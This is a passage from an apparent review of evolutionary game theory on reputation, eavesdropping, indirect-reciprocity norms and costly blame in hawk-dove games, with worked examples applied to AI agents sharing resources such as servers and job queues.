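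With V = 1, C = 2 and r = 0.2, the equations give 67 percent eavesdroppers, 25 percent hawks and 8 percent doves. About 32 percent of meetings end in a fight, and the average payoff is 0.18. This is better than with random meetings, because a hawk that often meets other hawks does badly. But eavesdropping cancels most of the reduction in fighting that relatedness would otherwise bring. With the same relatedness and no eavesdroppers, only 10 percent of meetings would end in a fight, and the average payoff would be 0.4.

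At a relatedness of r = 1/3, the whole population consists of eavesdroppers. Without eavesdroppers, hawks would have died out at this level of relatedness. As r increases further, doves gradually return, and above about 0.61 they are the only type left. At high relatedness, eavesdroppers mostly meet other eavesdroppers, whose records don't predict what they will do. They still get into some fights, whereas doves that mostly meet doves never do.

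These figures assume that each strategy is a separate inherited type. Baker and colleagues also studied a version in which each genotype produces a mixture of all three strategies. The results are the same when meetings are random, but when r is positive, eavesdropping never takes over, and doves take over only at r = 1.

Observers can also be wrong about who won the last fight. In the version with mixed offspring, aggression and fighting fall back towards their levels without eavesdropping as observers' judgments approach pure guesses. This makes sense, because a win is worth less if observers often mistake it for a loss. Errors can make eavesdropping itself more common when fights do little harm and relatedness is low, since they keep some eavesdroppers from attacking each other. Baker and colleagues describe these effects without showing the formal results.

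There is a narrow exception to Johnstone's result that eavesdropping increases aggression. With separate types, eavesdropping can make both hawk acts and fights rarer, but only if fights do little harm, observers' assessments are barely more accurate than guesses, and relatedness is moderate.

### When a win reveals strength

In Johnstone's model, winners are no stronger than losers, so a win is evidence that an agent is aggressive but not that it is more likely to win a fight if challenged. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt (2007) changed this assumption in *Social Eavesdropping* and got the opposite result.

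In the model, animals differ in strength and the stronger one always wins. Each knows its own strength but not its opponent's, and fights only if its strength is above some threshold. Fighting harms both animals, usually more when they are evenly matched. The model is simple to solve in the limiting case where the harm is the same for every pair. If the harm to each animal equals the value of the resource, a third of the population will fight a stranger, compared with half in the usual hawk-dove game, adjusted so that winners are harmed too. Differences in strength reduce aggression even without eavesdropping because a weak animal no longer has an even chance of winning.

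Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt then put the animals that are willing to fight into groups of three. Two fight while the third watches and then attacks the loser. The animals then decide whether to challenge an opponent they have seen win. In the same limiting case, only one animal in fifteen is strong enough to challenge a known winner after winning a fight of its own. A watcher that loses to the loser of the first fight should never challenge the winner, since it is certain to lose.

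This reversal is only partial because, in the model, the first fight always happens and the threshold against a known winner can't be lower than the threshold against a stranger. Weaker animals therefore can't start fighting to build a reputation, the behavior that increases aggression in Johnstone's game. The model does show that challenges to proven winners become rarer when a win reveals real strength. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt expect this effect to weaken if the stronger animal sometimes loses.

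They cite experiments on fish as support. Male Siamese fighting fish were more willing to fight males they had seen lose than males they had seen win, and green swordtails that had watched a fight were less likely to attack the winner. Both models predict these results, so to choose between them, an experimenter would have to compare the total amount of fighting with and without observers.

McElreath (2003), in *Reputation and the evolution of conflict*, also studied strategies that respond to reputation. According to Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt, McElreath concluded that reputation tends to reduce fighting at equilibrium. So Johnstone's result about fighting reputations does not hold in general.

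Experiments with people also suggest that reputation tends to reduce fighting. *Does information about toughness decrease fighting?* describes an experiment by Przepiorka and colleagues in which people met repeatedly in a variant of the hawk-dove game. Credible fighting reputations eventually reduced conflict, and a dominance hierarchy emerged. People may first have to fight to establish their places in the hierarchy.

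Whether a reputation for winning increases aggression among AI agents depends largely on why an agent keeps winning. If it has a faster connection or higher priority, its record predicts the next contest well, and rivals that yield avoid a fight they would probably lose. But if it wins only because it never backs down, yielding rewards persistence, and other agents can get the same reward by becoming equally persistent.

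### Reputations for fighting back

An agent may also want a fighting reputation to protect what it already has. *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?* (De Courson, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2023) simulates populations of 100,000 agents that try to keep their resources above a "desperation threshold". Agents below the threshold usually do best by stealing. The others choose to be either submissive or violent. Violent agents fight back when robbed and occasionally attack someone by mistake. Thieves look at several possible victims and prefer submissive ones.

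A single violent agent in a submissive population has all the benefits of this reputation and almost none of the drawbacks, because thieves always have an easier target and nobody else fights. As violence spreads, violent agents start to clash with each other, which slows the spread. But the remaining thefts fall on fewer and fewer submissive agents, until being submissive is too dangerous and everybody becomes violent. In the simulations, this happened once about 3 percent of the population was desperate.

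Violence could then outlast the desperation that caused it. Over a wide range of conditions, populations stayed fully violent if they started that way and mostly peaceful if they started peaceful. De Courson and colleagues found this only when desperation was persistent enough and a tough reputation gave enough protection. Even then, a small number of non-violent agents could be enough to tip a violent population back toward peace. In a simplification that favors violence, an agent gets a tough reputation just by choosing the violent strategy, even if it has never fought.

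In this model, tough agents push thieves towards other victims. A reputation for fighting back can also prevent an attack altogether, and *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021) examines when it does. In its game, a challenger meets the owner of a resource worth V and can respect the owner's claim or take the resource. If the challenger takes it, the owner can yield or fight. A fight leaves each with a net loss, L, which is (C − V)/2 in the hawk-dove game.

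In a single meeting, an owner who has just lost the resource does better to yield than to fight, so a threat to fight is not credible. A tough reputation could make it credible, but in earlier models, challengers learned the owner's reputation without any loss of payoff. In Berger and De Silva's model, checking it lowers the challenger's payoff. A challenger can always take the resource, always respect ownership, or check the owner's reputation and take only from weak owners.

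Suppose V = 1, L = 1.5 and checking reduces the challenger's payoff by 0.1. If fewer than about 7 percent of owners fight, a challenger does best to take without checking. If more than 90 percent fight, it does best to respect everyone. Checking is the best choice only between these two levels, where owners differ enough for the information to be useful.

Deterrence is never evolutionarily stable. If every owner fights, challengers gain nothing from the effort of checking whether an owner will fight, so they stop checking. Once all challengers respect ownership without checking, owners never have to fight, so owners who would yield can become more common by drift. Eventually there are enough of them that challengers do better by taking again. The only evolutionarily stable state is the one in which challengers always take and owners always yield.

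Deterrence can still last if challengers see only an owner's most recent response to a taking. Berger and De Silva assumed that agents switch to whatever strategy is currently best. From most starting points, populations then moved to a range of states in which challengers respect ownership and a large share of owners would fight. Along the way, challengers who check an owner's last response make it worthwhile for owners to fight, and then die out. No single state in the range is stable, but if small disturbances push a population out of the range, it returns.

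Giving challengers more information about owners' past behavior made things worse. If challengers can see a long record, they can estimate how often an owner fights, so the owner needs to fight only just often enough to make taking the resource unprofitable. With V = 1 and L = 1.5, the owner needs to fight 40 percent of the time. Owners converge on this rate, and once they are all alike, challengers stop checking records because doing so is useless. Owners then stop fighting, and deterrence collapses.

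Simulations of 10,000 agents that imitated successful friends and sometimes made mistakes gave similar results. In an example run where challengers saw one past action, about 70 percent of challengers ended up respecting every owner and 20 percent checked first. In a run where they saw 35 past actions, deterrence broke down. Across many runs, owners' payoffs fell steadily as the record grew longer and then dropped suddenly. An operator who publishes agents' full conflict histories to discourage attacks could therefore cause more of them. The risk depends on owners being able to fine-tune how often they fight, rather than always fighting or always yielding.

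Berger and De Silva's reputations discourage aggression partly because they depend only on how an agent behaved as an owner, so an agent can't earn one by robbing others. Johnstone's eavesdroppers don't distinguish between owners and robbers, so an agent that takes from a dove gains as much standing as one that fights off an attack.

### Whether observers yield or turn against the winner

In Johnstone's game, a winning record is valuable because of how observers respond to it. Suppose that 40 percent of the population did the reverse of eavesdropping, playing hawk against an opponent that won its last contest and dove against one that lost. With V = 1 and C = 2, the rest would settle at 10 percent of the population playing hawk and 50 percent playing dove. With 40 percent eavesdroppers instead, those two shares would be swapped.

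| 40% of agents | Hawks | Doves | Hawk acts | Fights | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yield to winners and attack losers | 50% | 10% | 70% | 44% | 0.06 |
| attack winners and yield to losers | 10% | 50% | 30% | 13% | 0.37 |

The observers have equally good information in both cases but respond to it differently. Agents have little reason to adopt the peaceful rule, attacking winners, of their own accord. In the ordinary mix of hawks and doves, a lone agent that attacked winners would earn 0.125, half as much as everyone else and a third as much as an eavesdropper. Even in the population where 40 percent of agents follow the rule, those agents earn slightly less than the hawks and doves (0.368 against 0.375), and a newcomer that yielded to winners would earn 0.465.

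Reputation deters misbehaviour more effectively if observers profit from turning against an offender. In *How Exploitation Launched Human Cooperation*, Bhui, Chudek and Henrich consider observers who exploit people with bad reputations, which discourages misbehaviour. Observers also need to agree on what earns a good reputation. *Culture Clash* compares groups that judge people by whether they punished wrongdoers and groups that judge them by whether they cooperated. Either kind of reputation can sustain cooperation within a group, but widespread tension can result when the two kinds of group meet.

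Attacking every winner is a crude rule because it also punishes agents that won without aggression. In the population where 40 percent follow the rule, doves win 37.5 percent of their contests, always by chance against an opponent that also played dove, and observers then attack them for winning. To spare doves, observers need to know how an agent won as well as whether it won, and they need a social norm that marks the aggressor as bad.

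## Which rules of judgement keep a population peaceful

Until now, blame has been an amount b that an aggressor loses. In models of indirect reciprocity, blame takes the form of bad standing, and the loss depends on how others act on it. The models have three parts:

- **A strategy** determines whether an agent plays hawk or dove, given its own standing and its opponent's.
- **An observer** watches each meeting and gives both agents a new standing, good or bad, which the whole population accepts.
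- **A social norm** is the rule that the observer applies.

The agents then meet new opponents, who act on the new labels. Researchers call the combination of a strategy and a norm a "moral system." The best-known strategy, the discriminator, plays dove against agents in good standing and hawk against agents in bad standing.

### One incident under three norms

When an agent in good standing plays hawk against a known aggressor, observers could treat this as more aggression or as a deserved response. The table compares three example norms from *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026).

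| What the agent does | Scoring | Standing | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays dove against a good opponent | good | good | good |
| Plays hawk against a good opponent | bad | bad | bad |
| Plays hawk against a bad opponent while in good standing | bad | good | good |
| Plays hawk against a bad opponent while in bad standing | bad | bad | good |
| Plays dove against a bad opponent | good | good | bad |

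Under Scoring, observers consider only the act, so an agent that attacks an aggressor gets the same label as the aggressor. Under Standing and Stern Judging, observers also consider whom the agent attacked, so the agent stays in good standing. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) calls such an attack justified punishment. If the agent plays dove against the aggressor instead, it keeps its good standing under Standing but loses it under Stern Judging.

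Scoring can make a population of discriminators more aggressive than one with no reputations. A discriminator plays dove only if its opponent is good, and under Scoring it becomes good only if it plays dove, so its new label copies its opponent's old one. Occasional errors flip labels in both directions, and the rule has no tendency to restore good labels, so half the agents end up in bad standing, however rare the errors are. With V = 4 and C = 10, agents then play hawk half the time, a quarter of meetings end in a fight, and the average payoff is 0.75. Without reputations, the hawk share is 40 percent and the average payoff is 1.2.

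Under Stern Judging, the same strategy does far better. A discriminator always earns a good label by following its strategy, so a wrong label lasts only until the agent's next meeting. If observers assign the wrong label 2 percent of the time, 98 percent of agents are in good standing, and the average payoff is just below the 2 that a population of doves would get.

### From donations to hawk-dove games

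Most research on these norms uses the donation game, in which one agent decides whether to give up some of its own payoff to help another. In 2004, Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched 4,096 moral systems for this game and found eight that were both highly cooperative and evolutionarily stable. Researchers call them the leading eight and number them L1 to L8. L1 uses Standing and L6 uses Stern Judging.

Under all eight rules, observers approve of helping a good agent, disapprove of refusing to help one, and excuse a good agent that refuses to help a bad one. The rules differ in how observers judge a good agent that helps a bad one, and in how they judge a bad agent that helps or refuses to help another bad one.

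The leading eight norms have held up well for donations. In *The Other Side of the Coin* (2024), observers judged the recipient of help as well as the donor. Of 65,536 possible norms, 512 supported stable and nearly full cooperation. Under each of the 512, observers judged donors in the same way as under one of the leading eight.

In a hawk-dove game, by contrast, both agents act at once, and the best reply to a hawk is to yield. Nakamura and Ohtsuki (2014), in *Indirect reciprocity in three types of social dilemmas*, tested 256 norms in such games, which this literature calls snowdrift games, and in prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts. In a stag hunt, each player does best by matching the other's action. Observers in their model considered both agents' actions and the opponent's standing. To pass, a norm had to let discriminators cooperate almost all the time and resist three other strategies: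 always hawk, always dove, and a contrary strategy that attacks good agents and shares with bad ones. In stag hunts, discriminators also had to withstand defectors better than unconditional cooperators do.

Twelve norms passed in at least one type of game. Eight passed in both snowdrift games and prisoner's dilemmas, and two of those eight also passed in stag hunts. One is Stern Judging. The other differs from it only in that observers don't blame an agent for giving way (playing dove) when an opponent with a bad reputation plays hawk.

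Unconditional doves make aggression more profitable because they share even with aggressors. They are harder to keep out than hawks because they behave exactly like discriminators except towards the few agents in bad standing. Nakamura and Ohtsuki found that the eight norms keep doves out in two ways. Suppose that V = 4 and C = 10, and that an agent in good standing meets a discriminator that observers have mislabelled as bad. The discriminator plays dove.

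- **Observers accept either response.** A discriminator takes the whole resource, worth 4, where an unconditional dove gets 2. Both keep their good standing. Four of the eight norms work like this.
- **Observers disapprove of sharing with a bad agent.** A discriminator gets 4 now and 2 in its next meeting. An unconditional dove gets 2 now, loses its good standing, and gets 0 in its next meeting. The other four norms work like this.

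These results weakened when Nakamura and Ohtsuki allowed agents to consider their own standing as well as their opponent's. None of the eight norms then kept discriminators stable in all snowdrift games. Only five combinations of strategy and norm were stable in all of these games, and in all five, agents in bad standing play hawk against agents in good standing.

### A search of a million moral systems

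Peña and colleagues allowed norms to use both agents' acts and both agents' standings. A strategy has to specify an act for each of four combinations of standings, so there are 2⁴ = 16 strategies. A norm has to specify a label for each of 16 combinations of standings and acts, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 norms. Together they make 1,048,576 moral systems. For each system, the researchers calculated two numbers:

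- **The cooperation index** is the probability that a randomly chosen agent cooperates (plays dove, in our case) once the shares of good and bad standing have settled.
- **The stability index** is the share of possible payoffs for which the system's strategy earns more than a few newcomers playing any of the other 15 strategies under the same norm. The researchers averaged it over snowdrift games, prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts.

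In the main calculations, observers assigned the wrong label 2 percent of the time, and 2 percent of attempts to cooperate failed. 1,024 systems stood clearly apart from the rest as both highly cooperative and highly stable. In all of them, agents in good standing play dove against good opponents and hawk against bad ones, and the norm is *consistent* with the strategy. A norm is consistent if observers call an agent good when it does what the strategy prescribes and bad when it doesn't, provided its opponent also followed the strategy.

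Consistency determines 8 of a norm's 16 labels and leaves the other 8 open, so each strategy has 2⁸ = 256 consistent norms. Four strategies discriminate in the required way while in good standing. They differ in what an agent does while in bad standing:

| Strategy | Against a good opponent | Against a bad opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain discriminator | dove | hawk |
| Contrite discriminator | dove | dove |
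| Petulant discriminator | hawk | hawk |
| Obfuscated discriminator | hawk | dove |

Consistency works because it makes the labels distinguish agents that follow the strategy from those that don't. Peña and colleagues proved that, if agents never make mistakes when acting, a system is consistent exactly when its followers have good labels more often than agents playing any other strategy. Under an inconsistent norm, some other strategy earns good labels at least as often as the population's own, so discriminators share with agents they should resist.

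Consistency doesn't guarantee peace, because a population is also consistent if its agents attack everyone in good standing and its observers approve. For peace, the strategy must also keep agents in good standing from attacking each other.

Of the leading eight, only L2 and L6 are consistent. L2 combines the contrite discriminator with a norm called Consistent Standing. This norm is the same as Standing, except that a good agent becomes bad if it plays dove against a bad opponent.

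### Why contrite agents are hardest to displace

Peña and colleagues looked for systems that are stable in every game, in the limit where agents never slip and observers almost never err. They started with the 114,688 systems in which nearly everyone is in good standing and cooperates, then removed every system that certain newcomers could invade in at least one game.

| Newcomers that the system must resist | Systems left | Leading eight left |
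|---|---|---|
| None | 114,688 | all |
| Agents that always defect | 12,800 | all |
| Agents that always cooperate | 4,608 | L2, L5, L6, L8 |
| Agents with another discriminating strategy | 256 | L2 |

The last 256 systems pair the contrite discriminator with each of its consistent norms, and they also resist every other strategy in the model. This proves that, among these 114,688 systems, exactly those that combine contrition with a consistent norm are stable in every game.

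Nakamura and Ohtsuki found no system that worked everywhere because observers in the earlier model didn't consider the agent's own standing. A contrite agent plays dove against a bad opponent only while it is in bad standing itself, so a consistent norm must approve of that act from a bad agent and condemn it from a good one.

The requirements are looser if agents play only snowdrift games. L1, which pairs the contrite discriminator with Standing, is stable in all of these games because unconditional cooperators can invade it only in stag hunts. The other six of the leading eight use the plain discriminator and are less stable. L4 and L6 fail over a third of the snowdrift payoff range, and L3, L5, L7 and L8 fail over all of it.

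Still, stability in every game is useful if agents don't know which game they are playing. An agent competing for server time may not know whether a clash would do more damage than the job is worth. Peña and colleagues point out that a population could instead use a different moral system for each type of game, but everyone would have to recognise the game and switch together.

### Applying the theorem to hawks and doves

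Game theorists use four letters for the payoffs in these games. In the hawk-dove game they are:

- T = V for a hawk that meets a dove
- R = V/2 for each of two doves
- S = 0 for a dove that meets a hawk
- P = (V − C)/2 for each of two hawks

Contrite agents can displace plain discriminators because they act differently when two agents in bad standing meet. Suppose a population of plain discriminators uses a consistent norm such as Stern Judging, with V = 4 and C = 10.

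- **A plain discriminator** plays hawk against the other bad agent and gets −3. Observers approve, so in its next meeting it shares and gets 2. Its total is −1.
- **A contrite newcomer** plays dove and gets 0. Observers disapprove, so its next opponent plays hawk and it gets 0 again. Its total is 0.

The newcomer does better even though observers condemn its restraint, because it avoids a damaging fight. In general, contrition displaces plain discrimination when 2S > R + P. With hawk-dove payoffs, the condition becomes 0 > V − C/2, or C > 2V. If C were 6 instead of 10, the plain discriminator would get −1 + 2 = 1 over the two meetings, and the contrite newcomer could not invade.

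The advantage is small, though, because at an error rate of 2 percent, only one meeting in 2,500 is between two agents in bad standing. In a small population, chance could easily outweigh this advantage for a long time.

### Why sharing has to add some value

The theorem requires 2R > T + S, so two agents must gain more in total when they share than when one takes everything. In the classic hawk-dove game, both totals equal V, so the game falls just outside the theorem's range.

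A contrite agent can regain good standing by yielding once. If the resource is worth V = 4, an agent that robs an opponent in good standing gets 4 instead of 2. It is then in bad standing, so it yields in its next meeting and gets 0 instead of 2, which restores its good standing. Robbing and then making amends brings 4 over two rounds, the same as sharing twice. Bad standing therefore amounts to blame of V/2, exactly enough to cancel a lone hawk's advantage.

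Now suppose sharing gives each agent a bonus of 0.5, so R is 2.5. Over two rounds, the deviator still gets 4 and a resident gets 5. The same totals apply when two agents in bad standing meet and one attacks instead of making amends. The bonus makes the contrite system strictly stable. It also means that contrition displaces plain discrimination only if C > 9, rather than C > 8, which C = 10 still satisfies.

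Without a sharing bonus, observers' errors give the deviator an advantage. One such deviator plays hawk except when it is in bad standing and its opponent is in good standing. If 2 percent of labels are wrong and agents never slip, it earns 2.04 per meeting among contrite agents, who earn 2. It gains because it sometimes meets an agent wrongly labelled bad, which it can rob without losing its good standing. If such deviators became common, they would fight each other, so they probably couldn't take over completely. At this error rate, a sharing bonus of just over 0.04 keeps them out.

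Sharing could add value if, for example, two agents on the same server reused each other's cached results. It could also be wasteful, as when a server loses time switching between jobs. In that case, 2R is less than T + S, and the theorem doesn't apply.

### Apologising and fighting as ways to regain standing

Under a norm consistent with the petulant discriminator, an agent regains good standing by fighting. Peña and colleagues compare this to honor cultures, although people in those cultures retaliate against the particular person who wronged them, which agents in the model cannot do.

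Their formulas show that the petulant system is stable in the classic hawk-dove game whenever C exceeds V, even without a sharing bonus. The table compares it with the other systems for V = 4 and C = 10, with 2 percent of labels wrong, no slips and no sharing bonus. A player who shares peacefully for two rounds gets a total of 4.

| Strategy, with a consistent norm | Robbing a good agent and then regaining standing | Meetings that end in a fight | Average payoff |
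|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0.04% | 2.00 |
| Contrite | 4 + 0 = 4 | none | 2.00 |
| Petulant | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4% | 1.80 |

Petulance deters robbery much more strongly than contrition, because agents must fight to regain good standing. But agents with an undeserved bad label have to fight too, which lowers the population's average payoff by a tenth. If sharing adds even a little value, contrition deters robbery well enough without these fights.

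Petulance also works only if fights do enough damage. With V = 4 and C = 2, a hawk gets 1 from a fight, so robbing and then fighting earns 5, while sharing twice earns 4. The contrite system still needs only a small sharing bonus.

When clashes do almost no harm, even a contrite population can barely punish an agent that never makes amends. Others play hawk against it because of its bad standing, so it gets (V − C)/2 per meeting instead of V/2 plus any bonus, a loss of only C/2 and the bonus. In a case like the job queue, where C is close to zero, bad standing would hardly reduce the payoff from constant polling unless others also excluded the offender.

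### Two labels, one opinion and a fixed norm

Some of these results depend on there being only two labels. If a robber had to yield twice before regaining good standing, it would collect 4 over three rounds while peaceful agents collected 6, and sharing would not need to add value, but two labels can't record how many times an agent has yielded. Observers could get a similar effect by accepting each act of contrition with probability one half, although agents with an undeserved bad label would then also suffer for longer. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) studies norms that assign labels with some probability, whereas Peña and colleagues consider only norms that always give the same label in the same situation.

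They also consider only meetings between two agents. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) examines groups that contribute to a common good and finds 128 norms that sustain high cooperation. These norms share the rule "all good, help; one bad, halt", so an agent in good standing stops cooperating if even one other member is bad. This could be a problem for a resource with many users. If 2 percent of agents are in bad standing, about 64 percent of groups of 50 contain at least one of them.

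Everyone in the model shares one opinion of each agent. A central registry could provide this shared opinion, but if observers form their own, one can see an act as justified punishment while another sees it as plain aggression.

Stability also doesn't show that a population would arrive at a particular system. Many systems are stable in hawk-dove games, including the petulant ones, and a population could settle on any of them. There is some evidence that agents can learn how to act when the norm is given. In the simulations of *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), agents that began by always defecting in a donation game could learn each of the leading-eight strategies. The strategies were stable if the weight agents gave to future payoffs exceeded the ratio of the cost of helping to its benefit.

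Finally, Peña and colleagues assume that newcomers may act differently from everyone else but always accept the same standard of judgement, so the theorem doesn't cover a group that approves of its own robberies. Observers also lose nothing by judging. In most meetings, agents lose nothing by punishing a bad opponent, because a contrite opponent yields, but they can lose a lot by punishing an aggressor that fights back.

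## Who bears the cost of blaming

An observer that blames an aggressor may have to turn down a useful trade, spend time on a report to the operator or risk a fight. The resulting drop in aggression benefits everyone, including observers that don't blame the aggressor. The earlier formula for the hawk share treated blame as a fixed loss, b, so it can't show whether observers would keep blaming under these conditions.

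### When only doves blame

In an earlier example, only doves blame, and blaming doesn't lower their payoff. With one random witness per act and V = 4, C = 2 and b = 3, hawks die out if they start below half the population and take over if they start above it.

This happens because a hawk's loss from blame shrinks faster than its gain from aggression as hawks become more common. At 40 percent hawks, a hawk gets 1.6 more than a dove through aggression but loses 1.8 to blame. At 60 percent, it gets 1.4 more and loses only 1.2.

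In general, a hawk's advantage over a dove is (V − pC)/2 − b(1 − p), so the tipping point is at p = (2b − V)/(2b − C). It exists only if blame exceeds V/2, the amount that deters a lone hawk, and V exceeds C, so that a hawk surrounded by hawks does better than a dove would. If C is larger than V, hawks damage each other too much to take over, and blame above V/2 eliminates them whatever their initial share.

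Stronger blame raises the tipping point, to 75 percent hawks at b = 5 and 89 percent at b = 10, but never to 100 percent. So in systems like the job queue, where a clash does almost no damage, a few peaceful newcomers that blame aggressive agents will not last if nearly all the agents there are already aggressive. An operator would have to replace enough aggressive agents at once to bring their share below the tipping point.

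### Silent doves

Now suppose that a witness loses k each time it blames a hawk, and that doves can choose to stay silent. The payoffs are:

- **Hawk:** p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V, minus b times the share of blamers
- **Blamer:** (1 − p)V/2 − kp
- **Silent dove:** (1 − p)V/2

Without silent doves, the population of hawks and blamers settles at a hawk share of p = (V − 2b)/(C − 2b − 2k). With V = 4, C = 10, b = 1 and k = 0.5, this share is 0.29, slightly above the 0.25 it would be if blamers lost nothing by blaming. Everyone earns 1.29, compared with 1.2 without any blame, so blaming is a net gain for the population as a whole.

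An individual agent does better by not blaming. A single silent dove in this population earns 1.43, because it meets the same opponents as the blamers and gets the same protection without losing any payoff by blaming. Researchers call such an agent a second-order free rider, because it behaves well itself but leaves the blaming to others.

The table shows what happens as silent doves spread. The middle row gives the hawk share at which hawks do as well as the average dove.

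| Doves that blame | Hawk share | Hawk earns | Blamer earns | Silent dove earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.29 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.43 |
| half | 0.35 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.29 |
| almost none | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

A blamer always earns kp less than a silent dove. As blamers disappear, hawks return, so the remaining blamers have more hawks to blame and fall further behind. Blame eventually vanishes, the hawk share goes back to 0.4, and everyone earns 1.2. The silent doves are now worse off than the blamers were at the start, but none can fix this alone, because a lone blamer would earn 1.0 and hardly affect the hawks.

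The problem arises because agents can choose to stay silent. In *Cooperation in the two-population snowdrift game with punishment enforced through different mechanisms*, da Silva Rocha (2016) compared two versions of a game like this one, the first with punishing as a separate strategy and the second with cooperators punishing defectors at a fixed frequency. Eliminating defectors took the same minimum level of punishment in both versions, but the result was more robust in the second, where defectors died out from any starting mix of strategies. A developer could similarly make every agent it ships report aggression by default, though this would last only as long as users had no reason to switch it off.

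Free riding is also less of a problem if agents interact only with their neighbours, because blamers can cluster and keep the benefits of blaming to themselves. According to *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024), earlier research found that costly punishment can't truly resolve social dilemmas in well-mixed populations but can in structured ones if the punishment is strong enough.

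Aggressors can punish too, which would raise k for anyone who blames them. But they are also tempted to leave the punishing to others. In the public goods game of *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017), defectors who didn't punish exploited the defectors who did, which allowed cooperators who punished to survive and sometimes to take over completely.

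### When blame removes the hawks first

In the example above, blame of 1 is too weak to eliminate hawks, so blaming keeps reducing blamers' payoffs. Suppose instead that b = 3, still with V = 4 and C = 10, and that all doves blame at first. Hawks die out, leaving no one to blame, so blamers and silent doves both earn 2 and their mix drifts at random.

A lone hawk that enters this population gains 2 from aggression and loses 3 times the share of blamers. Hawks therefore stay out as long as more than two thirds of the population would blame. If the share drifts below that, hawks return and blaming again lowers the blamer's payoff. Silent doves then do better than blamers, and the population moves to 40 percent hawks. With C = 2, hawks would take over entirely.

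Mistakes make this more likely. If 1 percent of acts are accidental hawk acts, a blamer earns 0.005 less per meeting than a silent dove, a small difference that always favors the dove. Stronger blame leaves a wider margin because the share of blamers needed is V/(2b), which is a fifth at b = 10.

With people, however, severe punishment does not always work better than mild punishment. In the group experiments of *If cooperation is likely punish mildly* (2013), also based on the snowdrift game, it persuaded more defectors to cooperate in the next round only when the costs were high.

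### Blaming those who stay silent

An obvious remedy is to blame agents that stay silent as well. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this a metanorm and simulated it in 1986. Each of 20 agents could defect, which raised its own score by 3 points and lowered every other agent's by 1. Any agent that saw the defection could give up 2 points to lower the defector's score by 9. Agents inherited two traits: boldness, which set how much risk of detection they would accept, and vengefulness, the probability that they punished a defection they saw.

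Axelrod concluded that punishment on its own would usually collapse. He then let agents give up 2 points to make anyone who had seen a defection and not punished it lose 9. The norm against defecting became established in all five runs, each 100 generations long.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran the same model 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm was almost always established after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed in the long run. When defections are very rare, vengefulness doesn't affect payoffs and can drift downwards, as the share of blamers can in a population of doves. The few remaining defections are also the least likely to be seen, so agents are seldom punished for ignoring them.

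Surprisingly, the norm held in almost all runs when Galan and Izquierdo raised the defector's gain from 3 to 10. It held because agents defected a little more often, which gave the others regular occasions to punish those who stayed silent about a defection and kept vengefulness high.

Axelrod's result also depended on extreme penalties. In one round an agent could gain at most 3 by defecting, but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. Galan and Izquierdo thought it more realistic that people would object less to a failure to punish than to the offence itself. When they cut both the penalty for failing to punish and the punisher's loss from imposing it to a tenth of their original values, the norm quickly collapsed.

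Blaming silence leaves open who will blame the agents that don't. In the hawk-dove example with b = 1, suppose that each silence has one random witness. A dove no longer gains by staying silent if it loses at least 0.7 whenever a blamer sees it ignore a hawk. But an agent that blames hawks and ignores silent doves avoids the loss from imposing this second penalty. Keeping such agents out would take a third penalty, and so on. The advantage of ignoring silence is tiny while silence is rare, so blame for silence might decline slowly, but nothing in the game reverses the decline.

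Axelrod's model avoids this regress by assuming that a single trait governs both kinds of punishment. Galan and Izquierdo doubted that the norm could last without that link. The assumption might hold for an AI agent whose training gave it a general disposition to enforce rules, but not for one whose user can tell it to report aggressors and ignore everything else.

### Blame as a signal of trustworthiness

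Blaming would leave the blamer no worse off if it brought at least k in later dealings, or 0.5 for each hawk blamed in the example. If agents rewarded blamers out of duty, the free-rider problem would arise again. But if blamers make better partners, agents benefit from choosing them, and nobody has to reward the choosers in turn.

*Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) models punishment as a way for agents to show that they can be trusted. Some agents do best by cooperating when trusted and others by exploiting that trust, but potential partners can't see which type an agent is. Punishing a selfish act costs an agent either less or more than a partnership is worth, and trustworthy agents more often face the lower cost. One reason is that victims or leaders may reward those who deter harm, and these rewards should be worth more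 to agents that already benefit from cooperating. As a result, agents punish when the cost is low, and agents choosing partners accept only those that punish.

The signal has to be more informative when choosing badly is riskier. In one set of simulations, the expected loss from exploitative partners was twice the expected gain from trustworthy ones, so choosers did best to reject an agent picked at random. But trustworthy agents were four times as likely to lose little by punishing, which was enough to make punishers worth accepting.

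Jordan and colleagues then tested the model with pairs of people online. The first person in each pair could pay to punish a stranger who had refused to share money. The second then decided how much money to entrust to the first. People entrusted 16 percentage points more of their money to punishers than to non-punishers, and punishers returned 8 percentage points more than non-punishers did.

The signal almost disappeared when people could also show their character by sharing money themselves:

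| | Only punishing possible | Helping also possible |
|---|---|---|
| People who punished | 41% | 30% |
| Extra money entrusted to punishers | 16 points | 4 points |
| Extra money punishers returned | 8 points | none |

Helping was a strong signal whether or not punishment was possible. Even when it was possible, choosers sent helpers 37 points more, and helpers returned 22 points more. This seriously limits how much blame can signal in the hawk-dove game, where an agent can show good conduct simply by sharing. An agent should gain the most trust from blaming others when observers have few other ways to judge it.

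People don't seem to compete for partners by punishing more. In an online experiment reported in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani, 2022), third parties could spend up to 45 cents to punish someone who had divided money unfairly. About 58 percent spent nothing, and the average was 9 cents. People spent more when a future partner would learn of their decision, but the chance to be chosen by that partner had no clear further effect. Those who punished more were more trustworthy, but failing to punish was weaker evidence of bad character than failing to help, so not punishing carries fairly little risk to a person's reputation.

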